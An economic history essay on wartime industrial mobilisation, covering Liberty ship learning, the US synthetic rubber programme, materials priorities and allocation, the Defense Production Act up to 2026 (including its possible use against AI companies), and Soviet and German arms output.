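For decades economists used Liberty ships as a model case of learning from experience, because many yards built the same product and recorded the hours worked. But economists had little information on how much equipment each yard added. For *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) collected the missing figures from the National Archives, along with data on ship quality. His estimates of the learning rate changed noticeably once he included capital, and he found that part of the measured productivity gain came from lower quality.

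The effect of added capital is easy to underrate. In the standard formula, with a capital share of 0.3, tripling the equipment per worker multiplies output per hour by 3^0.3, or 1.39, even if nobody learns anything. If the yards had, hypothetically, tripled theirs, that alone would have cut the hours per ship by 28 percent. Learning and other factors would then have had to explain a 60 percent rise in output per hour instead of the full 122 percent.

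Thompson measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop serious fractures, which could endanger its crew. In a riveted hull, a crack often stops at the edge of a plate. Welding joins the plates into one continuous piece of steel, so a crack can run much further, and some welded ships broke in two. The labour records did not show whether a yard had saved hours through skill or by hurrying its welds.

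In a 1997 draft, Thompson called several assumptions behind the learning explanation "mistaken" and strongly associated Calship's gains with added capital and falling quality. The published version is more cautious and seems the safer guide. Controlling for capital can reduce the estimated learning rate without eliminating it, and Ilzetzki found gains in aircraft plants even after allowing for floor space. Experience probably accounts for a good part of the fall in labour hours, but projecting the raw learning curve onto a new industry assumes that the industry will also get comparable new equipment.

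Economists had also claimed that the yards quickly lost much of what they had learned as workers left. Using better records, Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found much lower rates of forgetting, possibly zero. Switching from Liberty ships to the newer Victory ships was more disruptive. Some yards laid off workers until the yards were ready or moved them to rebuilding the slipways, and the savings from repetition stopped for a while.

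### Two years of indecision about rubber

The United States used 775,000 tons of rubber in 1941, nearly all of it from plantations in South-East Asia. Chemists already knew how to make a substitute by linking two chemicals, butadiene and styrene, into long chains, but American industry had no large plants for making it. The Germans called this rubber Buna S and had put it into tyres by 1938. Standard Oil of New Jersey held American rights through a patent-sharing agreement with the German chemical cartel I.G. Farben, and its executives raised the subject with the Army and Navy in January 1939.

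According to Solo's *Synthetic Rubber* (1959), a study for a Senate subcommittee, a government committee proposed in July 1940, after the fall of France, to build plants for 100,000 tons a year. It reached that figure by adding up what interested companies offered to build. Jesse Jones, who ran the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the federal lending agency that would have to pay, doubted the need and cut the plan to 40,000 tons in November. The companies had submitted their proposals by mid-January 1941, but no action followed. An official memorandum in February concluded that the country had enough rubber in sight for about three years.

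In March 1941 the agency proposed a "shadow" plan of four small plants with a combined capacity of 10,000 tons, but no plant to make butadiene. The companies protested that substantial production would take two years to thirty months, and that planning on paper would hardly shorten this. In May the government returned to a plan for 40,000 tons, but no one had begun building a butadiene plant when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Five weeks after the attack, the official target was 400,000 tons.

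Solo considers the 100,000-ton plan clearly better than what replaced it, though he concedes that this would have been hard to prove at the time. By the companies' estimate, plants begun in July 1940 would have reached full output between July 1942 and January 1943. Engineers would also have found the faults in the processes before repeating them in the much bigger plants.

### Alcohol or petroleum

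Butadiene could be made from petroleum gases or from alcohol, which distillers make from grain. The first plans relied mostly on petroleum, partly because officials believed there was no alcohol to spare. In January 1942 the government ordered whisky distillers to turn 60 percent of their capacity to industrial alcohol, and by spring the shortage had become an apparent surplus. Jones later testified that he had thought alcohol was only for drinking, but in May, under pressure from a Senate committee, his agency assigned it about a third of the programme.

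Critics of the petroleum route pointed out that it competed with high-octane petrol for military aircraft, which needed the same kinds of equipment and the same refinery gas, butylene, from which Standard Oil made butadiene. The dispute became so public and bitter that in August 1942 Roosevelt appointed a committee made up of the financier Bernard Baruch and the presidents of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He also asked it to consider how much scarce material the rubber plants should get.

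Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942) produced the *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* in only five weeks. They calculated that the country had 578,000 tons of natural rubber in stock in July 1942 and could expect to import 53,000 tons by the start of 1944. Military and other essential users would need 842,000 tons in that time, excluding tyres for private cars. Synthetic rubber would have to supply the remaining 211,000 tons.

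The committee reported that nobody was in charge of the programme. Several agencies had overlapping powers, and the government relied on one part-time adviser for technical judgement. In February it had also failed to take up a Soviet offer to share more than ten years' experience of making synthetic rubber. The committee nevertheless advised against switching processes, because it judged that each would eventually work and that no alternative would yield more rubber in 1943. It urged the government to "bull the present program through". It also asked for one official with full authority, more plants, a speed limit of 35 miles an hour, and nationwide petrol rationing to save tyres rather than fuel. Within a week, Roosevelt appointed William Jeffers, a railway president, as rubber director.

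The committee was too optimistic about the conflict with aviation fuel. It thought that good administration could prevent serious trouble, but in 1943 the fuel programme took butylene, equipment and labour from the petroleum plants. Alcohol plants made 129,685 of the 157,435 tons of butadiene produced that year, and 65 percent of a far larger total in 1944. They ran at up to twice their rated capacity. Solo calculates that 163,000 tons of extra alcohol capacity would have been enough to replace the 415,500 tons of petroleum capacity the government built, and he calls nearly all of that petroleum capacity a waste of wartime resources.

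His calculation relies on something planners in 1942 couldn't have known, which is that the alcohol plants would produce so far above their rated capacity. Petroleum was also the cheaper raw material once demand for aviation fuel eased. But his other argument doesn't depend on hindsight. Alcohol processes were simpler, and factories abroad had already used them for years, so they were the better choice when time mattered most.

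### Output, and why it came late

The government owned the synthetic rubber plants, and private firms ran them for a fee. American Affairs counts fifty-one plants and puts their cost at about a third of the Manhattan Project's. *Technical Reports and Standards*, a Library of Congress guide, gives the two programs equal costs. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, so the Baruch committee's figure of more than $600 million for investment fits the lower estimate. The higher estimate may include the cost of running the plants.

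Buna S became GR-S, for "government rubber, styrene". The polymer-science teaching site pslc.ws gives its output by year, from which the growth factors and doubling times follow:

| Year | GR-S output (tons) | Growth factor | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | | |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 49 | 2.1 |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 1.1 | 69 |

The factor of 49 is large mostly because the plants made so little in 1942, as with tanks in 1940. This matters for forecasters of robot production, for whom the rise from almost nothing makes rubber an attractive reference case. American Affairs gives more than a million tons for 1945, which is hard to reconcile with this series. The other two main types, butyl and neoprene, would have added only about 200,000 tons even if every plant in the 1942 programme had run at full capacity.

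The programme missed its targets in 1943, the critical year. The Baruch committee had wanted 596,000 tons of all synthetic rubbers that year, and the plants made 217,235. They made 1,373 tons of butyl, Standard Oil's own invention, instead of 60,000. The committee had also forecast that a four-month delay would hold Buna S below 200,000 tons, which turned out to be about right. Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* reported that in 1943 Jeffers expected 254,000 tons of synthetic rubber in total.

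Part of the delay came from the plants' dependence on one another. Buna S required a styrene plant, a butadiene plant and a third to link the two chemicals by polymerisation. Crews could build all three at once, but in 1942 butadiene was the bottleneck. Builders also competed for valves, compressors and steel with a war construction programme of about $17 billion. Time reported that early in 1943 a White House official settled the rival claims by allowing Jeffers plants for 452,000 tons, 43.6 percent of what the Baruch report had called for.

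No one had run the processes at anything near the planned size, and money could not buy that experience. To save materials, officials had ordered a standard polymerisation plant that combined the ideas of four companies. The Baruch committee noted that nobody had ever run such a plant and urged officials to finish one quickly so that engineers could learn from it. The processes that had been developed longest gave the least trouble. Phillips Petroleum's method of making butadiene from natural gas, by contrast, never exceeded 60 percent of its rated capacity in 1944.

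Converting refineries was supposed to fill the gap. Petrol rationing had left refineries idle in early 1942, and oil companies proposed adapting them to make "quick butadiene", which the Baruch committee thought could begin within six months. Construction began almost a year after the first proposal, when the refineries were already busy with war orders. The remaining firms used old equipment and later had to replace much of it.

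The United States relied on its stockpile of natural rubber to get through 1943. Stocks and imports totalled 497,000 tons that year, more than twice the output of synthetic rubber, and the armed forces accepted smaller allocations. Solo adds that the Allies were lucky to need less rubber in 1943 than planners had feared, because they postponed the invasion of France until 1944.

In 1944 the shortage shifted from synthetic rubber to tyre-making capacity and natural rubber. Tyre factories needed about a third more time to work synthetic rubber than natural, and the largest truck and aircraft tyres still required natural rubber. Stocks of synthetic rubber more than doubled in the first half of the year, from 43,806 to 104,495 tons, while natural stocks ran dangerously low.

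### Why ships came sooner

Ships probably came so much sooner than synthetic rubber mainly because a shipyard can start production before it is finished, and because the ship programme started earlier. If three of ten slipways are ready, the yard can lay three keels while construction crews work on the other seven, and its welders gain experience in the meantime. A rubber programme with finished styrene and polymerisation plants but no butadiene produces no rubber, and its operators learn little.

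The ships also made better use of existing designs and industry than rubber did. Builders had a proven hull, a familiar engine and a steel industry that already rolled plate. They needed a huge amount of steel, about 17.7 million tons for the 2,580 ships in ATD's count, at 6,850 tons each. The assembly method was new, but yards could improve it while delivering ships. For rubber, American firms had patents, laboratory results and some small plants, and they had to turn these into large chemical works before they could deliver anything. Tyre makers could not work out how to use the new rubber in quantity until the works supplied it.

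More money could have built more plants in parallel, and the government did hedge by paying for several butadiene processes at once. But money could not shorten the wait for the first large plants to run. The plant at Institute, West Virginia, shipped its first butadiene about nine months after alcohol gained its larger share of the programme. In March 1944, however, officials still expected some large petroleum plants to reach full capacity only in the second half of the year. That was at least thirty months after January 1942, the upper end of what the companies had predicted and close to the 31 months that new aircraft assembly plants took on average.

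In the next emergency, the government restarted synthetic rubber plants it had built during the war. According to the Truman Library (1952), this was mainly how it raised output from an annual rate of 270,000 tons in January 1950 to 850,000 in January 1952. Its engineers needed no new processes, and the 1952 rate was higher than output in the best wartime year.

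## Government power over materials, from wartime priorities to the Defense Production Act

In 1942 the builders of synthetic rubber plants, aviation-fuel refineries and warships all wanted the same valves, compressors and steel, and the government had rated all their orders as urgent. These priority ratings obliged suppliers to fill rated orders before unrated ones. They were the main American tool for directing materials until 1943, when officials switched steel, copper and aluminium to allocation, in which the government decides how much of a scarce material each user receives.

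### How the top rating lost its meaning

An Act of 28 June 1940 let the President put Army and Navy orders ahead of private and export orders. In May 1941 Congress extended this power to subcontracts and to orders for countries receiving American aid. Suppliers cooperated voluntarily at first, but in February 1941 the Office of Production Management, the civilian agency that Knudsen ran, made priority ratings compulsory for aluminium and machine tools, and later for other materials.

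A rating travelled down the supply chain with the order. If the Army rated a tank contract A-1-b, the tank maker could put the same rating on its order for gears, and the gear maker could put it on its order for steel. The steel mill then worked through its orders from the highest rating to the lowest.

A priority system only works while most orders have a low rating. An officer lost nothing by asking for the top rating for his contract, and if his colleagues had it and he didn't, his contractor was served after theirs. The top class, A-1, was soon divided into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and orders accumulated in the highest ones. In the summer of 1942 the Army-Navy Munitions Board, which ranked military orders, added a new series, AA-1 to AA-4, that took precedence over even A-1-a, with AAA for emergencies.

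Suppose steel mills can roll 1 million tons in a quarter, and orders with the top rating come to 1.3 million. Lower-rated orders get nothing, and the ratings give the mills no way to choose among the top-rated ones. If the mills choose more or less at random, each top-rated order has a 77 percent chance of being filled on time. A tank that depends on five separate steel orders, for its hull, gun, engine, tracks and gears, then has a 27 percent chance (0.77⁵) of getting all five on time. About three quarters of the tanks are delayed by at least one late order, even though the mills are running at full capacity.

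The basic fault was that ratings ranked orders without limiting the total amount of material that top-rated orders could require. In mid-1942 the War Production Board, which had replaced Knudsen's agency in January, tried to control quantities as well. Under its Production Requirements Plan, each large user of metal reported its stocks and expected needs, and the Board told it how much it could buy that quarter. But the Board was now dealing with thousands of separate factories and had no good way to tell which ones made parts for the same weapon, so it could easily give a tank maker enough steel and leave the maker of its gears short.

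### Whether the military programme fitted the economy

No system for allocating materials could work if the military programme was too big for the economy. In January 1942 Roosevelt called for 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks that year, and 125,000 aircraft and 75,000 tanks in 1943. American plants never built as many as 30,000 tanks in a year.

The economist Robert Nathan led a small planning committee at the War Production Board. Simon Kuznets, who had built the first detailed American estimates of national income, worked for the committee. He estimated how much the whole economy could produce with the available workers and hours, then subtracted what civilians needed to get a ceiling for war production. He compared this ceiling with separate estimates for raw materials, factories and labour.

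Civilian uses shrank by roughly an eighth between 1939 and 1944. By the same subtraction, a defence programme nearly a third larger would have shrunk them by about a third.

Kuznets and Nathan argued that the military goals for 1943, roughly $93 billion in munitions and war construction, were well beyond what the economy could produce. They warned that trying to meet them would divert steel and machine tools from existing plants to new ones, which would then stand idle for lack of materials. Factories would also make too many of some items and too few of others that the forces needed to use with them. The committee proposed cutting and rescheduling the programme, and setting up a high-level body to coordinate strategy and production.

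Nathan sent the analysis to General Brehon Somervell, the head of Army supply, in September 1942. Somervell replied scathingly and recommended hiding the document from thoughtful men. He considered the estimates too uncertain to justify cutting the Army's requirements, and he objected to involving economists and politicians in strategy. He was right that the estimates were uncertain, since nobody had seen the American economy at full capacity, and a goal slightly out of reach may get more out of contractors than a comfortable one. But these are poor reasons to set a goal a fifth too high, because the extra orders compete for the same steel.

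The argument peaked at two heated Board meetings in October, after which the military agreed to review its goals. In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut the 1943 programme to about $80 billion. Much of the cut fell on the Army's ground equipment, and part of the programme moved into 1944.

The historian Jim Lacey argues that the economists also helped persuade the Army's leaders that they could not equip an invasion of France in 1943. Their work may well have strengthened the case for delay, but the Allies' decision in July 1942 to invade North Africa first had already made a 1943 landing unlikely, and they were also short of shipping and landing craft.

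### The Controlled Materials Plan

In November 1942 the Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which covered only steel, copper and aluminium. Almost every weapon needed at least one of these metals, so whoever controlled them could control most of war production. The plan was designed by Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had seen how ratings failed while running the Army-Navy Munitions Board. It started in the second quarter of 1943 and applied in full from July.

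The plan worked in quarterly rounds:

1. A claimant agency, such as the War Department, the Navy or the Maritime Commission, listed what it wanted to have made. Its contractors supplied bills of materials showing how much of each metal one unit required and when. The agency multiplied these by the number of units.
2. The War Production Board added up the requests and compared the total with expected supply.
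3. The Board's requirements committee divided the supply among the claimants. An agency that received less than it had asked for had to reduce its own programme.
4. Each agency divided its share among its main contractors, giving each an allotment with an identifying number.
5. The contractors kept what they needed and passed the rest on to their subcontractors.
6. Each firm ordered metal from a mill, quoting the allotment number, and the mill had to treat the order as a firm claim on its output.

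Each agency could give out only as much material as it had been allotted. Makers of standard goods used in many programmes, such as electric motors and pumps, received their allotments directly from the Board, because no single agency could represent all their customers.

Take the 1 million tons of steel from the earlier example, with hypothetical requests that again total 1.3 million:

| Claimant | Request (thousand tons) | Allotment (thousand tons) |
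|---|---|---|
| Army | 600 | 450 |
| Navy | 400 | 320 |
| Merchant ships | 200 | 160 |
| Civilian supply | 100 | 70 |
| Total | 1,300 | 1,000 |

The Army had planned 2,000 tanks at 30 tons of steel each, or 60,000 tons. Its allotment is a quarter below its request, so it cuts trucks more than tanks and settles on 1,600 tanks. These need 48,000 tons of steel and, at half a ton each, 800 tons of copper. A factory building 400 of the tanks receives 12,000 tons of steel and 200 tons of copper. It keeps 7,000 tons of the steel for hulls and passes 3,000 to the firm that makes transmissions and 2,000 to the firm that makes guns. All three firms can now place orders that the mills have room to fill.

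The Army ends up with fewer tanks than it wanted, but it knows in advance how many, and those tanks get their transmissions and guns. The agency that understands the weapons also now decides what to give up, instead of a sales clerk at a steel mill.

Under the plan, agencies could inflate their requests in the expectation of a cut, and the paperwork was heavy. Other materials and parts still depended on ratings, so shortages of components such as bearings and valves could still delay finished weapons. Early in 1943 the Board began scheduling production of the scarcest components plant by plant.

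It is hard to say how much the Controlled Materials Plan added to output. Field dates the peak of mobilisation to November 1943, only four months after the plan came fully into force, so most of the rise in production took place under the earlier, faulty priority ratings. New factories and the end of car production probably did more to raise total output. The plan more likely helped by balancing production, so that a given quantity of metal yielded more complete weapons, but it came too late to be tested in the chaotic conditions of 1942.

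### Controls on workers

The government had much weaker powers over workers than over metal. After Pearl Harbor the main unions promised not to strike, and from January 1942 a National War Labor Board settled disputes. In July the board limited most general wage increases to 15 percent above the level of January 1941, and in October Congress extended wage control across the economy. These limits held back inflation, but a plant short of workers could no longer outbid the others. Many firms offered health insurance and other benefits instead.

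The War Manpower Commission, created in April 1942, had to steer workers without the power to order civilians into particular jobs. Its strongest tool was the military draft, because men in essential jobs could have their service deferred. From 1943 it also barred workers in essential industries from moving to better-paid jobs elsewhere without a release certificate. On the West Coast, where aircraft plants and shipyards competed for the same people, officials introduced a system close to a priority rating for labour in autumn 1943, capping each plant's workforce and sending job-seekers to the most urgent plants first.

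In January 1944 Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law that would have let the government assign civilians to jobs, a power Britain had taken in May 1940. Congress never passed one. American officials could seize a plant or mine when a strike threatened war production, as they did with the coal mines in 1943, but seizure mostly changed who was formally in charge, and the government still needed the miners to agree to work.

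### The Defense Production Act of 1950

The wartime powers lapsed after 1945, and Congress rebuilt them in September 1950, less than three months after North Korea invaded the South. Levin (2025), testifying to Congress for its research service, traces many provisions of the Defense Production Act to the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. The original Act had seven titles, of which Nicastro (2024), in similar testimony, gives the fate:

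| Title | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priorities and allocations | In force |
| II | Requisition | Lapsed June 1953 |
| III | Expansion of productive capacity and supply | In force |
| IV | Price and wage controls | Lapsed April 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labour disputes | Lapsed April 1953 |
| VI | Credit controls | Lapsed June 1953 |
| VII | General provisions | In force |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gave the President nearly all the powers Roosevelt's officials had used, and in 1951 the government brought back the Controlled Materials Plan for the Korean War. Today the Act still lets the President rank orders, allocate materials and pay for new capacity, but it no longer includes the powers to take property and control wages.

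The President cannot easily reclaim these powers without Congress. When a strike threatened the steel industry in April 1952, Truman seized the mills on his own authority instead of using the slower procedures that Congress had provided. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, and the strike went ahead.

Title VII defines the Act's terms, empowers the government to collect information from firms, and sets rules that let competitors cooperate on defence needs. The Act's definition of national defence is broad, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists energy production, space, stockpiling, aid to foreign countries and the protection of critical infrastructure among the activities it covers. Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* quotes former Senator Phil Gramm, who called the Act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous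 American law".

### What a rated order compels

Under the regulations that implement Title I, a priority order is rated either DO or DX. DO orders go ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders, which the Defense Department reserves for its most urgent programmes, go ahead of both. Keeping the number of DX programmes small is the safeguard against a repeat of 1942, when too many orders had high priority. As in the war, contractors must pass the rating on to their suppliers. The Defense Department issues hundreds of thousands of rated orders each year, most of them routine.

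A firm that receives a rated order generally has to accept it, and must reschedule other work if it can't otherwise deliver on time. Wilful refusal is a crime, though the maximum penalty is only a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Act also protects a firm from damages if obeying a rated order makes it break another contract.

A firm can turn down a rated order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Title I excludes contracts of employment, so a rating can't oblige anyone to work for the contractor. The President can't use the Act to fix wages or prices without new authority from Congress. The Act also requires the President to make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, which goes well beyond rating a single order. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President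 must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply.

A rating can't increase capacity either, so ratings meet small urgent needs quickly but large ones poorly. If a factory makes 100 large electrical transformers a year and has 300 on order, a new customer waits about three years. With a DX rating, that customer's transformer goes to the front of the queue and may arrive within months, while most other customers wait a few days longer. But if the government rates 200 transformers, the last one still takes two years, and every unrated customer waits two years more.

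### Paying for capacity, 2025–2026

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government address shortages of capacity with loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and promises to buy. For most of these incentives, the President must first determine that the product is essential to national defence, and spending above $50 million on a single shortage requires an act of Congress. But the President can waive these requirements in a national emergency, or to prevent a shortage that would severely harm defence, and recent presidents have done so fairly often.

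Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Defense Production Act since the 2020 fiscal year, including $10 billion for the pandemic. The Trump and Biden administrations also used Title I of the Act for medical supplies during the pandemic. Since 2025 the emphasis has moved to minerals, energy and weapons.

Trump invoked Title III for minerals in an executive order in March 2025. That July, MP Materials, an American company that mines rare earths, announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, making the government its largest shareholder. The company cited the part of Title III on purchases and subsidies, but the Act does not mention buying shares. A reform bill before the House would allow such investments only below 15 percent of a company's equity, and only if the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms.

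The Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion under the Defense Production Act for the 2027 fiscal year, more than twice everything Congress had provided since 2020. The request included $5.6 billion for missile and munitions production, $6.8 billion for critical chemicals and $6.4 billion for strategic materials. Explosives and propellants depend on chemical plants, so the money for chemicals may matter as much to shell output as the money for munitions. The administration had not received the funds by the autumn. The stopgap funding law that runs until 11 December bars the department from starting new production lines or raising production rates above 2026 levels, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

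Trump issued a series of energy determinations in April 2026, including one that natural gas pipelines, processing and storage were essential to national defence. In October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries. Later that month, The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported a further memorandum on oil production, refining and pipelines, which attributed the shortage to long lead times, permits and supply-chain limits. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described funding for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

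The refinery money is unlikely to lower fuel prices soon. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* cites analysts who said that American refineries were already running flat out and that bringing idle units back takes "months and calendar quarters". The United States also refines more petrol and diesel than it uses, and world markets, disrupted by the Iran war, set the price. Extra refining capacity may still be worth having, but funding it as a defence measure doesn't shorten the wait for equipment.

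Critics say these uses show that the Act has drifted from its purpose. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have turned a tool for war into a general means of subsidising favoured industries. The Act has drifted, but the more serious problem for mobilisation is that most of these projects would need years to produce anything. From 1938, Britain and France paid in advance for capacity at American aircraft plants, and this approach works best when the money arrives well before the emergency.

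### An expiry date every few months

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950. It lapsed on 30 September 2025 and was restored in November. During the gap, agencies could not make new awards under the Act, but firms generally kept working on those already funded, according to the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, judged that for government contractors the loss of the power to issue ratings probably mattered most. Four sections never expire, including the protection from damages and the rules for cooperation between firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

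Congress then extended the Act to January 2026, and again to 30 September. An August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to 11 December. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) records that Trump signed the resulting stopgap law on 2 September. He was still invoking the Act in late October, so the final law evidently kept the extension. By the end of that month, Congress had not decided what would happen after 11 December.

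The House reform bill would extend the Act to September 2031. The committee responsible approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April, and in June a member proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill. The bill would let the President use Title I only to deal with a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This limit would be loose, because presidents declare national emergencies readily and dozens are in force at any time. The repeated short extensions may weaken the Act more than this limit would. A firm considering a plant that takes three years to build has little reason to rely on a purchase promise that the government may lack the power to renew after three months.

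### The Act and AI companies

The government first used the Act on AI developers to obtain information. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training the largest models, those using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report their plans, security measures and safety test results. He relied on the Act's Title VII power to collect information from industry. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

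In February 2026, the government came close to using the Act much more forcefully. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline and threatened either to invoke the Act or to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential to national security. Anthropic still refused, and Hegseth didn't invoke the Act. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth applied the supply-chain risk label, which Anthropic challenged in court.

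No order under the Act followed, so no court had to decide whether one would have been lawful. The government could have argued that Title I covers services as well as goods, and that Anthropic was already selling Claude to the military. Anthropic could have answered that its usage limits were part of its regular terms of sale, which a buyer with a rated order has to accept. Much would also have depended on whether the limits were in the contract or in the model. If they existed only in the contract, the department was asking for the same product on different terms. If Anthropic had trained the model to refuse certain tasks, the department was asking for a product that didn't exist, which is where the legal case for a rated order is weakest.

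In AI 2027, a 2025 forecast written as a story by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, the Defense Department gives a DX-rated contract to OpenBrain, the fictional company that leads the American AI industry. As competition with China intensifies, American officials draw up a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from OpenBrain's rivals and give them to OpenBrain. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted, but suggest that the government might bring them in and buy them off.

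The caveat is well founded, because the title that allowed requisition lapsed in 1953 and the steel case is a bad precedent for seizing property without statutory authority. The plan would have a stronger legal basis if it left the rivals as owners. Title I lets the President allocate services and facilities as well as materials, so the government could try to place DX-rated orders for computing time on OpenBrain's behalf, and the rivals' other customers would have to wait. The rivals could still contest whether a rated order can displace their own research. The courts stopped Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, which is evidence against the scenario's assumption that Congress and the courts would be too slow and too deferential to restrain the White House.

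Moving computing power between companies would probably take far less time than converting a car plant, since the same chips can train or run many different models, but it would not be instant. In the same scenario, China pools its companies' computing power, and in the first stage only about half of what is suitable for AI goes to the national project. The rest is busy running services such as social-media recommendations, or sits in clusters too small and scattered to be useful. The pooled chips are of different types, which makes them hard to connect and program, and the fictional engineers need about a month and a stolen AI system to get them working almost as smoothly as the American ones. Even if that estimate is optimistic, the delay is short compared with the 31 months a wartime aircraft plant took. But pooling only changes who uses the existing chips, and a government that wanted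 more would still have to wait for factories to make them.

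## The Soviet Union and Germany in the Second World War

Congress never gave Roosevelt the power to assign civilians to jobs. Stalin and Hitler could compel almost anyone to do almost anything, so their war economies show how much faster a state can redirect industry by force. The two countries had industrial workforces of about the same size, and German workers were more productive in peacetime. Soviet arms output nevertheless came within 5 percent of its peak by the last quarter of 1942, according to the economic historian Mark Harrison (2000), in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*. German output began to level off 18 months later. (Mark Harrison is not the Harrison who wrote *What It Takes to Mobilize for War*.)

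### Moving the factories east

When Germany invaded in June 1941, much of the Soviet arms industry was in the invasion's path, in Leningrad, Ukraine and other western regions. According to Harrison's *Industry and the Economy* (2009), Stalin told the managers of Leningrad's Kirov tank factory on the second day of the war to look into moving to the Urals, the mountain region between European Russia and Siberia. On the third day he ordered the removal of the country's main rolling mill for tank armour from Mariupol, in southern Ukraine, and set up a committee to organise a general evacuation.

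*Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943*, from the online archive Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, counts 1,523 large enterprises that moved in two waves, the first from June to December 1941 and the second in the summer and autumn of 1942. Between 17 and 25 million people moved as well. Harrison estimates that the factories filled a million railway wagons and made up as much as an eighth of Soviet industrial assets. Almost half of the factories went to the Urals, and most of the rest went to the Volga region, western Siberia or Soviet Central Asia.

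Crews dismantled the machines and sent them east on railways that were also carrying troops and ammunition west. Moving a factory too early meant losing weeks of production, but waiting too long meant losing the factory. There were too few wagons and loading crews, and many trains arrived in towns that had no spare housing or electricity. Stalin ordered the destruction of whatever could not be moved.

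The Kharkov tractor factory was evacuated in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again seven weeks later. In Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, a manager named Emelyanov and his crew installed a heavy press for tank turrets within a fortnight, sleeping and eating beside it. The job normally took four to six months. Emelyanov told this story in a Soviet collection of heroic war memories, so he may have exaggerated. Other factories that had moved in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers.

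Even seven weeks is far shorter than the 31 months that new American aircraft plants took on average to reach full operation. Evacuated factories arrived with their machine tools, some of their engineers and a finished design, so they avoided the long wait for tools that delayed American firms. They still needed buildings, power and workers, and a lack of workers was often the bottleneck.

Historians disagree about how much of the factory evacuation the government had planned. Harrison writes that Soviet war plans assumed a defence at the frontier, and that nobody had thought about saving the factories behind it. A 2021 article, *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance*, describes earlier projects that named the factories to move and prepared sites for them in the interior. The confusion of 1941 suggests that any such plans were of little practical use, but earlier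 construction in the Urals helped a great deal. The Kirov factory's equipment, for example, went to a city that already had a large tractor works.

### Tanks and aircraft

Harrison gives the following output, in thousands. Tanks include self-propelled guns.

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tanks | 2.8 | 6.6 | 24.7 | 24.0 | 29.0 | 22.6 |
| German tanks | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 18.3 | 4.4 |
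| Soviet combat aircraft | 8.3 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 | 20.9 |
| German combat aircraft | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 | 7.2 |

Soviet tank output rose 3.7-fold from 1941 to 1942, doubling every 6.3 months, and then levelled off. American tank output doubled every 8.4 months between 1941 and 1943.

To allow for different starting levels, Harrison also fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each country's war production:

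output = k / (1 + e^(a + bt))

Here output is a share of the wartime peak, t is time in years, k is the ceiling, a sets the curve's position in time, and b (a negative number) sets its steepness. Output takes 4.4/|b| years to climb from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling. His estimates of b imply 2.4 years for the United States, 2.8 for Britain in the First World War, 3.3 for the Soviet Union, and 4.4 for Britain in the Second World War. The curve is too smooth to capture the Soviet jump, since it puts output in late 1942 at only about four fifths of the peak. No sensible curve fitted the German figures, and the best fit had a ceiling 569 times the output Germany reached.

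Harrison explains the Soviet lead mainly by mass production. During the 1930s the government forced arms factories to standardise their parts, despite resistance from engineers used to craft methods. Soviet plants built nearly 30,000 tanks and more than 40,000 military aircraft between 1930 and 1940. Most of the tanks and planes in service in June 1941 proved unusable or were soon lost, but the factories retained the production experience. A single factory built 15,000 Il-2 ground-attack planes during the war. At the beginning of 1944 German industry was making 42 types of aircraft and 18 types of armoured vehicle, while Soviet industry was making 18 and 6 types respectively. The German armed forces accepted smaller numbers of weapons in order to have specialised models and frequent improvements.

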